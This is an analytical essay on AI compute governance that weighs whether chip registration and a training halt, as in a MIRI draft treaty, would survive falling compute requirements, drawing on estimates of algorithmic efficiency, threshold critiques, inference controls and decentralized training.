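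A week after the rule took effect, people familiar with Moonshot said the company expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Its next model, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027, and one person said that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall (Faisal, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, 2026). In July, before the rule, Moonshot had planned to make K4 much larger than K3 and was looking for more Nvidia Blackwell chips (Chen, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, 2026).

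This is the best recent evidence that access to chips still limits AI development. Moonshot is among the most capable companies behind the leaders and can use every published method for efficient training, yet its own people reportedly think that losing foreign chips would halve the pace of its releases. That forecast comes from unnamed insiders, though, and assumes a complete loss of access, which hasn't happened. Faisal notes that Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

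The chip rule's effects are also hard to separate from those of OpenAI and Anthropic's crackdown on distillation. The Chinese company Z.AI is late with its flagship model, GLM-5.5, and one source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot has meanwhile started to distill models from Google and Meta, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

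Scarcity can also push a developer toward efficiency. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in the same week, The Business Times reported. The model has 750 billion weights, and the company says it matches models with two to three trillion. If that is right, Z.AI has made up for part of its shortage with better design.

Even taken at face value, Moonshot's expectation amounts to a delay. If each release still brought the same advance, a follower that would have needed three years to reach a dangerous ability would need six. The extra three years would be very useful to a government building defenses, but a government enforcing a permanent halt would face the same problem at the end of them.

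### What a halt does to the head start

Critics reply that a head start helps only if society adapts while the leaders keep advancing, and a halt stops the leaders. In the earlier example of two developers with threefold gains, suppose governments ban all training above 10^24 FLOP as soon as the leader finds the dangerous ability, after 2.1 years. The follower trains at exactly that limit, so it can legally continue. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate and the limit stays the same, the follower still develops the ability after 6.3 years. Without a halt, the leader would by then have had far stronger models to defend against the follower's. Under the halt, the leader's best model is four years old and no better than the follower's.

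Pilz and colleagues' own theory supports this objection. They write that when models reach a performance ceiling, the leaders stop gaining much from greater efficiency while the access effect continues, so the followers catch up. Their examples are tasks such as reading handwritten digits, which classifiers solved almost perfectly in the early 2000s. A legal limit on training would have much the same effect as a performance ceiling.

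Pilz and colleagues also concede most of the practical point, which puts them closer to Barnett than their emphasis on large developers suggests. A pause among developers probably works only while few of them can build the dangerous models, and during a long pause the access effect would let more developers build them. Preventing that could take global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and even then full control "may remain an elusive goal." If a future model were inherently uncontrollable, it wouldn't be enough for the leading companies to refrain from building it, because others would eventually be able to.

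One answer from those who expect compute to stay decisive is that governments could let a few supervised developers keep training models for defense. This would preserve the performance effect, but the halt would no longer be complete, and rival countries would have to trust the license holders.

Large-scale computing also matters for inference. If two developers have equally good models but one has a hundred times as many chips, that developer is more powerful because it can run a hundred times as many copies. Pilz and colleagues think this could preserve a substantial defensive advantage even near a performance ceiling. A halt on training would leave that advantage in place. Running models at scale takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions in July 2026 because it lacked the compute to meet demand for K3, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid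 US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026).

Extra copies are plausibly most useful for finding and fixing software flaws, because that work is easy to divide. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. Extra copies also wouldn't help much if the danger were that nobody could control the models.

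Finally, the follower may not keep getting threefold gains each year. Large developers find many of the better algorithms through experiments that a halt would cut back. Some gains may also grow with the amount of compute used, so small runs would benefit less. In the example, the follower is still a factor of 100 short of the ability when the halt begins. It would close that gap in 4.2 years with threefold annual gains, but would need 11.4 years if the gains slowed to 1.5-fold.

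## The argument against relying on control of computing power

Barnett and Pilz disagree about how long control over chips will keep working, but both think it works now. Some critics conclude from the same trends that governments shouldn't rely on controlling compute at all, however early they start. These critics give different reasons and prefer different alternatives.

### Where AI stops and ordinary computing begins

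Mueller (2024) argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* that AI is not distinct enough to govern separately. Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes a worldwide digital ecosystem of computing devices, networks, data and software. What people call AI grew out of advances in all four, and the problems they blame on it had already appeared in earlier computing. A government trying to control AI would therefore also have to control chip production, cloud services, data, software and the internet, and no state has authority over all of these. Mueller expects such attempts either to be unworkable or to centralize power in ways that could "backfire on their proponents".

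This is incomplete as an argument against a halt. If frontier training needs all four components, governments can stop it by withholding one, provided they can do so without disrupting everything else. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, favors controlling chips for much the same reasons as MIRI, namely that governments can count and withhold them.

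Mueller also calls AI applications "indistinguishable from computing", and researchers have partly tested that claim. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers using signals such as power use and network traffic identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises the training.

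A classifier's usefulness also depends on what share of the jobs it monitors are training. If it correctly identifies 95% of training jobs and 95% of other jobs, 95% of its alarms would be correct in a data center where half the jobs are training. Across general-purpose computers, where perhaps one job in a hundred is training, only 16% would be correct.

The reply to Mueller is therefore strongest while a halt covers only specialized hardware. A registration threshold of 16 H100s exempts ordinary computers, but if efficiency gains forced governments to register gaming computers too, governing AI would come close to governing computing in general.

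In *The Myth of AGI*, Mueller attributes the fear of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence to three related fallacies. Mueller would deal with the harms of intelligent applications through ordinary digital governance, asking whether each restriction is necessary, proportionate and workable. This approach includes no way to stop frontier training, and Mueller sees no need for one. Readers who agree that the fear of catastrophe is mistaken have no reason to want a halt, whether or not governments could enforce one.

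### Compute as a measure of danger

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker accepts that governments can measure compute but doubts that the amount used indicates much about risk. She examined the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. Neither government had justified its number. Developers use scaling laws, formulas that relate compute to how well a model predicts text, but these are much less reliable at predicting when a particular ability will appear, and many are based on fewer than 100 models.

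Hooker's main evidence is that small models had begun to beat large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with at most 13 billion weights rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of weights. An 8-billion-weight model trained on about 22 times as many tokens as Falcon would have used just as much compute. Hooker cites several studies that make a better comparison, finding that improved methods raise performance when compute is held fixed.

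A FLOP count also leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous or safe. Two models can have the same count even if only one has had safety training. Developers can add tools, search and longer inputs with little or no extra training. Hooker cites one estimate of 5- to 20-fold gains from a few techniques applied after training.

Different fields also need different amounts of compute. The executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models, but only for those trained mainly on biological sequences, so it could miss a general scientific model with similar abilities. One specialized model exceeded the threshold sixfold without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors.

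Hooker proposes instead scrutinizing the top 5 to 10% of models each year, ranked by an index that includes compute as just one of several measures. Governments would say which risks worry them and choose tests to match. They would also standardize how developers count FLOP, for instance in systems that combine several models.

Events since 2024 have mostly strengthened this critique. Developers now make trained models much more capable by letting them reason at length or try a problem many times. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in a model that uses more inference. The numbers are illustrative, but 10^24 FLOP is also the training limit in the MIRI draft.

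The extra inference does not always require a large cluster. A model with 100 billion weights would use about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to make a thousand attempts at a problem, each a thousand tokens long. At 40% utilization, an optimistic figure for inference, 16 H100s could do that in about half a minute. A group below the registration size could therefore gain extra ability on a few hard problems, though it could not serve millions of users this way.

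Fixed thresholds are also becoming less selective while missing more of the models that advance the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, whereas Hooker expected the EU's rule to cover only a handful when it took effect. Some of the 2026 Claude models advanced the frontier using less than 10^26 FLOP.

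### A rough filter or a legal limit

Defenders of thresholds concede most of Hooker's facts. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls thresholds imperfect and insufficient, but still a key tool for regulating general-purpose AI. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that a threshold only selects models for closer attention. If it selects a harmless model, the developer pays for some unnecessary tests. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, accepts using thresholds to make a few big companies talk to the government, but not as a basis for rules that impose real costs on developers.

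A halt is the most burdensome policy, so errors matter more. A training limit may fail at its purpose if it misses a dangerous model, and it forbids useful work if it catches a harmless one. Scher and colleagues set their limit so low because they accept catching more harmless models in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Their caution responds to the ignorance Hooker describes, but it doesn't make FLOP a better measure.

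Hooker didn't design the remedy of always selecting the top 5% of models for a halt, and it would not work for one. It would let the other 95% through even after all of them had become dangerous. Heim and Koessler think effective compute, which adjusts a FLOP count for better algorithms, is a more promising measure. Under it, a run of 10^24 FLOP with methods three times as efficient would count as 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A legal limit could then stay the same while algorithms improved, but regulators would have to know how efficient each developer's methods were.

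These proposals use compute both as a measure, meant to show which models are dangerous, and as a physical input that governments can take away. Hooker's criticism applies mainly to the first use. A government that switched off every large cluster would stop all large training runs, even if FLOP were a poor predictor of how dangerous each one was. Poor measurement would, however, make it hard to decide which clusters are small enough to leave running.

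### Controlling how people run models

If more ability now comes from inference, governments could regulate that stage directly. Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, examined twenty tools for doing so, drawing on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Some tools monitor use by counting tokens or tracing requests to an account. Others prove which model produced an answer, and still others block harmful outputs, cap a customer's use or suspend access.

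Fifteen of the twenty rely on technology that commercial providers already use. For example, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps request logs for 60 days when customers use some of Anthropic's most capable models through its cloud.

Ansari then asked whether each tool would hold up against adversaries with different resources and roles. The table shows how many tools were rated adequate against two of those roles: a user who sends requests to someone else's service, and a deployer who operates the service.

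| Adversary | Low resources | Medium resources | High resources, up to a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Deployer | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Ansari rates seventeen tools inadequate against a state-level deployer and three partly effective: secure hardware that attests which model it is running, cryptographic signatures on a model's actions, and rate limits. Nearly all the others fail because a state can run the model on its own machines, where no outside company meters requests or filters answers.

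A second rater checked seven of Ansari's judgments of how ready the tools are and agreed exactly on five, but this check did not cover the counts in the table. The zero for state deployers doesn't depend much on fine judgments, though, because most of the tools need the deployer's cooperation.

Publicly downloadable models create the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone who runs one at home doesn't need a provider's permission and can train it further to remove its refusals. Controls outside the model, such as separate filters or account suspension, still work after that retraining, but only while the model runs on a platform that applies them.

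Monitoring inference also intrudes more on ordinary people than monitoring training does, because inspectors may look at what individuals ask rather than only at a developer's project. Ansari compares this to communications surveillance and notes that the law on it is unsettled. But countries without large training clusters have little influence over training, so rules on deployment may be the only ones they can enforce.

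Rules on inference are a useful defense against ordinary misuse, but they can't replace control over chips in an international halt. Ansari reaches a similar conclusion. Some of the tools depend on hardware that can report its location or certify its work. When developers can substitute inference for training, controlling chips becomes more important, because both run on them.

### Breaking the bottleneck on purpose

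Developers of decentralized training object to the concentration of chips itself. Long (2024) wrote *Decentralized Training Looms* for Pluralis, a company that wants people to train large models together on their own hardware. Long expects the best model to win most of the market because users can switch easily, and expects the profits to go to a few companies that are already enormous. Pluralis's stated aim is an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to this "emerging oligopoly". Long also wants guaranteed access to base models and the freedom to build on them without permission.

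Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, give the same motive, writing that "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier." Their company, Spheroid Labs, divides a model into blocks so that nobody has to own hardware able to train the whole model. The project's best result so far came from a small text model on a single GPU, so it is better evidence of its developers' aims than of their ability to compete at the frontier.

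Both companies have a commercial interest in decentralized training, but the worry about concentrated power is widely shared. Kryś and colleagues warn that decentralized training could make AI harder to shut down, but accept that it might also reduce harmful concentrations of power. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) favor using compute to govern AI only with safeguards for privacy and against concentrated power.

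A halt would limit this concentration by stopping the leading companies from training stronger models, which limits how far they can pull ahead. But it would also preserve their existing advantage in models and chips, and give governments new power to decide who may train models.

As a compromise, governments could rent out computing power in monitored data centers, fund public models below the training limit, or require companies to sell access on equal terms. These measures would spread the benefits of AI without spreading the ability to train frontier models. They would not satisfy Long, who wants people to be able to train models without anyone's permission, whereas a halt requires someone who can refuse permission and enforce that refusal.

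Evidence can inform this choice but can't settle it. People who expect the next models to threaten human survival will probably tolerate considerable state control to prevent them. Those who think that unlikely, and expect a few companies or governments to abuse a monopoly on AI, have reason to want the bottleneck removed. Even people who agree on both probabilities may weigh the harms differently. Long's essay doesn't compare these harms, since it leaves the effects on AI safety to later posts.

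### If monitoring began today

Starting early would do the most to answer Mueller's doubts about feasibility, because governments could register chips while only a few companies make them and ordinary computers are still far below the relevant size. This would not protect a halt indefinitely, and it would not answer Mueller's view that the danger is imaginary.

A register of chips doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is, so governments could start one before they had a good measure of that danger. Hooker's objection would still apply to bans. Governments would need a better measure before they banned anything, and FLOP counts will probably become less informative as developers rely more on inference. Early monitoring could help by showing how much compute goes to each kind of work.

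The objection from Pluralis and Spheroid Labs would still apply and might become stronger. The earlier governments begin monitoring and the better it works, the more firmly they control who can build advanced AI. Barnett warns that the opportunity is closing, but these developers are trying to close it, so his warning gives them no reason to support monitoring.

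## How fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling

How long a limit of 16 H100s would remain effective depends heavily on the yearly efficiency gain, and researchers disagree about how large that gain is. Barnett's range of 3 to 60 times a year combines estimates that used different methods. The low end comes from a study of pretraining between 2012 and 2023, and the high end from an analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025.

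### Copying an ability and advancing the frontier

Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the minimum compute needed to match an ability that an existing model already has. If the minimum needed to reach a given test score falls from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in a year, catch-up progress that year was tenfold.

Frontier progress is how much better a model a leading developer can train with the same compute because its methods have improved. It is harder to measure because someone would have to use, say, 2020 methods in a training run as large as today's, which nobody wants to pay for. Researchers extrapolate from smaller runs instead.

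A government that fears others will copy a dangerous model needs to know the catch-up rate. If it instead wants to prevent a dangerous ability from appearing at all, the frontier rate is a better guide, because developers would have no earlier model to copy.

### Lines through the most efficient models

The most direct method is to plot the training compute of models that reach a given score against their release dates and fit a line. Aaron Scher, lead author of the MIRI draft treaty, did this in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), using training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten common benchmarks. For a given score, Scher listed the models that had reached it in order of release and kept only those that used less compute than every earlier one. The slope of the line through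 these models gives the yearly catch-up rate at that score.

Scher repeated this at twelve score levels. The median rate was 16x a year. An average using weights that Scher chose by judgment was 57x, which the title rounds to 60x. After considering other research, Scher's best guess was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

The average is much higher than the median because a few lines are implausibly steep. Each of these is based on only two to eight models, and the steepest implies a gain of 30,000x a year. Anson Ho, who has led several studies of the subject at Epoch AI, gives an even more extreme example in the 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models would imply a gain of more than 200 million times a year (5^12).

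A critic objected that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving Scher's result. Many people think their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. If so, the next ordinary model to reach the same score would look like a breakthrough in efficiency. Scher acknowledges one such case. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute.

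In response, Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x. The critic agreed that the two models were not the main cause and that 3x was too low for catch-up progress, but still trusted the median more than the average.

Errors in the compute estimates are a more serious problem. Because the method keeps only the models with the least compute, a model whose compute is badly underestimated is likely to be one of them. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates around 200x, mostly because of a few wrong entries in the database. Scher corrected those, but smaller errors of the same kind would still push the rate up. Missing data could push it either way, since many closed models have no good compute estimate.

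The line for scores of at least 20 is probably the most reliable, because GPT-4 was about the first model to reach that level, eight models set successive records, and the data cover 28 months. Its rate is 8.6x a year, well below Scher's headline figures. When Scher dropped one record-setter at a time, the rate ranged from about 8x to 33x.

Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly an eleventh of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall about 47-fold a year. The newer model generated about seven times as many tokens on the tests, but it uses only about 3 billion weights for each token instead of 72 billion, so its inference still took fewer operations. Some of the saving came from switching to a mixture-of-experts design, which activates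 only part of the model for each token, and a developer can make that switch only once.

### Equations for compute, ability and time

The other common method is to fit an equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analyzed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured ability by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In simplified form, their equation is:

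loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The exponents α and β describe how quickly the loss falls as the model and its dataset grow. The terms with a and b represent better methods, which have the same effect as adding weights and data. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the compute needed for a fixed loss falls at the rate a + b.

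Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given ability halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gave 2x to 6x a year, citing a 2024 study.

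Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. But Ho and colleagues found no two models in their data that differed by even 10,000-fold. They also warned that their work doesn't show that very small training runs can match very large ones, as a run on an unregistered cluster would have to.

The equation also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that this assumption is false and can distort the result. Developers know how good their methods are when they decide how much data to use. If those with better methods use less data, data will look less useful than it is, and the equation will attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the developers with the best methods also have the most data, the equation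 will attribute too little of the improvement to the passage of time.

Some evidence suggests that the estimated rate is too high. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so Whitfill calculates, as a first pass, that the rate could be overstated by a factor of nine. If the exponential growth rate for the whole estimate were divided by nine, the gain would be about 1.1x a year, and compute requirements would hardly be falling. Whitfill cautions that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and the original paper attributed the gap to the size of the models in its data. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

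Whitfill thinks the problem affects almost every estimate based on existing models. Scher's lines are probably less affected, because Scher didn't have to work out how much each extra token or operation helps. The lines show how little compute developers ended up using, whatever the reason.

A later study replaced text prediction with benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single ability scale. They then related ability to training compute:

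ability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe. With k fixed, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The average k was 0.168, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

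This estimate depends on k, which comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family gives a gain of 4x a year and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20x. Across all three model families, the plausible range is 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues also tried drawing lines, as Scher later did, and got a median of about 10x, with individual results from 2x to 400x. They considered that method less reliable, but Scher replied that it at least used more than twelve models.

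*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a third measure of ability, the time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper estimates a gain of about 3.5x a year, with an interval from roughly 2x to 40x.

### Estimates from 2026

In the February 2026 Epoch AI essay, Ho reviewed these studies and gave a best guess of 10x a year for all training, including reinforcement learning, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This is a judgment, and Ho acknowledged that it might change from day to day.

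The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), is lower, at about 2.5x a year with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. Half the weight goes to an estimate of inference efficiency, because Tadepalli wanted to know how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. That estimate comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), whose *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5x to 10x a year, or about 3x for open models once the effect of cheaper hardware is removed. The rest of Tadepalli's average comes from older work, including Ho and colleagues' 2024 study and a study of image classifiers, so it adds no new evidence about training and isn't a reason to reject Ho's higher guess.

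No clearly better figure appeared later in the year. Epoch AI's research page on the subject, *AI software progress*, lists work up to September 2026 but no estimate of the rate newer than Ho's. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, gives growth rates for training compute, chips and model abilities, but not for efficiency.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
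| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining compute for a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a fixed benchmark ability | 6x | 1x–50x |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Training compute for a fixed time horizon | 3.5x | 2x–40x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference cost of a fixed score, without hardware gains | 3x | 1.5x–6.8x on one science test |
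| MIRI (Scher) | Least training compute for a fixed score, 2023–2025 | 16x–57x | 2x–200x around a best guess of 20x |
| Epoch AI (Ho, 2026) | All training compute, by judgment | 10x | 2x–50x |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average, mainly inference | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x |

The ranges overlap, but the studies share many of the same models and compute estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

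### Why the estimates differ

Post-training explains part of the gap. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study left out everything after pretraining, and developers have since made large gains in post-training. According to the Epoch AI essay, early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as ten times more compute would have. Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training improves 3x a year, but has not explained the number. If that is right and pretraining also improves 3x a year, the total is about 9x a year, close to Ho's best guess.

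Some of the apparent saving in compute may come from how researchers count it. Scher's data, which run up to September 2025, mostly count only pretraining. Scher thinks later training stages added less than 10% for most of the models. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning. If future estimates leave it out, a developer that moves compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning will appear to have reduced its total training compute. The scores also come from each model's highest reasoning setting, so some newer models may need less training compute because they use more compute for inference.

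Better data probably explains more of the fall in compute than better algorithms do. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10x a year would mean that DeepSeek's methods were nearly a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. But developers now filter their text carefully, pay experts to write examples and generate a lot of training data with other models.

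*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a skeptical essay from February 2026, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer have raised compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Its writer claims no expertise in training language models. As a check, the essay uses nanochat, a small training project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The essay's guess is that this 600-fold saving comes from cheaper hardware (6x), learning algorithms (5x), better use of the chips (2.5x) and better data (8x).

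Nanochat reproduces GPT-2's ability by training for three hours on eight H100s, which takes about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP at 40% utilization. GPT-2 took about 10^21 FLOP, so the compute needed fell roughly thirtyfold in seven years, or 1.6x a year. That rate is much lower than any of the central estimates in the table. It comes from an actual reproduction of an old ability, but only for one small model, and some newer methods may help more in large runs.

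Distillation can let developers catch up much faster. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with only 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. For this reason, Ho and colleagues' 2025 study excluded models known to be distilled. Scher includes them because someone copying an ability can use any existing model. Both choices suit the questions being studied, but developers often don't say whether they used distillation.

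Tuning to benchmarks probably makes the measured rate too high. Developers train for popular tests, and test questions can leak into training data. The Artificial Analysis index also includes tasks such as using software tools, which few developers trained for in 2023. A newer model can therefore beat an older one partly because its developer prepared it for the test. Ho expects this to inflate the estimates only slightly, because some of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

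The rate also appears to differ from one ability to another. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines the scores that developers can attain with a given pretraining budget, using about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. On four of six tasks, limits estimated from earlier models predicted the scores of later ones well, but in mathematical reasoning the score attainable with a given budget kept rising.

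About 10x a year seems the best estimate for copying an ability that an accessible model already has. Ho's judgment and the line at GPT-4's level both support it. For an ability that no model has shown, 3x or less is easier to defend, because a developer would have nothing to distill.

### When a frontier run would fit into 16 H100s

A frontier run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. To fit it into the 16 that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, the compute needed for the same ability would have to fall by a factor of 32,500 / 16, or about 2,030. The time this takes is:

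years = log(2,030) / log(yearly gain)

The last column of the table allows the small cluster to run for a full year, which reduces the necessary gain to about 500-fold.

| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | Years until a 90-day run fits | Years until a one-year run fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Low end of Tadepalli's range | 18.8 | 15.3 |
| 2x | Low end of Ho's 80% interval | 11.0 | 9.0 |
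| 3x | Ho and colleagues, 2024, rounded | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| 10x | Ho's best guess, 2026 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 60x | Scher's weighted average, rounded | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Ho's 80% interval alone allows for anywhere from about two to eleven years. A government that planned for 3x but faced 10x would have less than half the time it expected.

These dates are for today's frontier abilities and assume that the chosen rate continues for years, which is a large extrapolation. The best-supported line, at GPT-4's level, fell by a factor of about 150, and a 2,030-fold gain would be more than ten times that. The calculation also assumes that small runs benefit as much as large ones, although Gundlach and other researchers have found that some of the most important gains grow with scale.

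A benchmark average may also be a poor guide to dangerous abilities. The compute needed could fall faster than average for mathematics or hacking, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. It could fall more slowly for abilities that depend on scarce laboratory data. An ability that first appears in a run of 10^27 FLOP would also take longer to fit within a given compute limit than one that first appears at 10^26. The delay would be one year if the compute needed falls 10x a year.

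Distillation matters most for the timing of a halt. If governments stop training before anyone has built a dangerous model, nobody can distill one, and the fastest catch-up rates don't apply. If they stop afterward and the model's weights or answers are available, a small group can use them, and the same 16 H100s could become dangerous years sooner.

The compute figures cover only the final training run. The developers that set Scher's records could usually test their methods on far more than 16 chips first. A small group could repeat a published method with the listed compute, but if the best methods stay secret, it would have to find its own and use additional compute on failed attempts.

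### Measurements that would settle the rate

Tadepalli calculates that knowing the efficiency rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration, more than all the other inputs combined. Knowing the rate would be at least as useful for a halt, because it could narrow a planning range of two to eleven years.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown retrained public image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match a leading 2012 model had fallen 44-fold. They called for routine reporting of training efficiency. Developers can get this from the learning curves they already record, but a useful report today would also have to cover reinforcement learning and the compute that went into any stronger model used as a teacher.

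Experiments could answer Whitfill's objection. Researchers would train models with old and new methods and set the amount of compute themselves, so that a developer's skill could no longer be confused with its budget. They would have to do this at several scales, because the usual model assumes that better algorithms multiply the value of compute equally at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that this model is wrong if the gains favor large runs. Ho would like to see such experiments at larger scales than before, along with separate measurements of post-training.

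Two past predictions are also easy to test. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 66 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025, after roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later the most efficient model to score 65 would need about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold drop. The critic who questioned Scher's method predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirteenfold drop. The deadline passed on September 29, 2026. Checking both forecasts requires reliable compute figures for the models released by then and scores on the same version of the index.

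The most informative measurement for a halt would be a yearly trial at the treaty's compute limits. Independent teams would get 10^22 or 10^24 FLOP and, under secure conditions, try to score as high as they could on tests of dangerous abilities. Only some teams could use the outputs of stronger models. The difference in scores between the two groups would show how much catch-up progress depends on access to those outputs.

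## Whether efficiency would keep improving during a halt

Nearly all of these yearly rates come from a period when developers were using far more compute each year. Under a halt on large training runs, researchers would have less compute for finding new methods, and some methods improve efficiency mainly in large runs. If efficiency improved only slowly, the MIRI draft's registration threshold of 16 H100s might remain adequate for a decade or more, compared with less than three years if efficiency tripled each year.

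### What it took to develop today's methods

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and noted the combined speed of the chips. The table gives some examples, with the hardware converted to H100-equivalents.

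| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP in the paper's experiments | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | The design behind today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.1 |
| AdamW (2017) | A rule for adjusting the weights | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| Tensor parallelism (2019) | Splitting a model across chips | 7.0 × 10^22 | 65 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balancing model size against data | 1.1 × 10^23 | Unknown |
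| FlashAttention (2022) | Faster calculation on the same chips | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| FP8-LM (2023) | Training with 8-bit operations | 1.1 × 10^23 | 16 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Predicting several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | Unknown |

A quarter of the 36 innovations Barnett studied took almost no training compute, mostly because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers didn't have to train a whole model to check them. Barnett found that capping total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, or hardware at eight H100s, would still have allowed about half of the innovations. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

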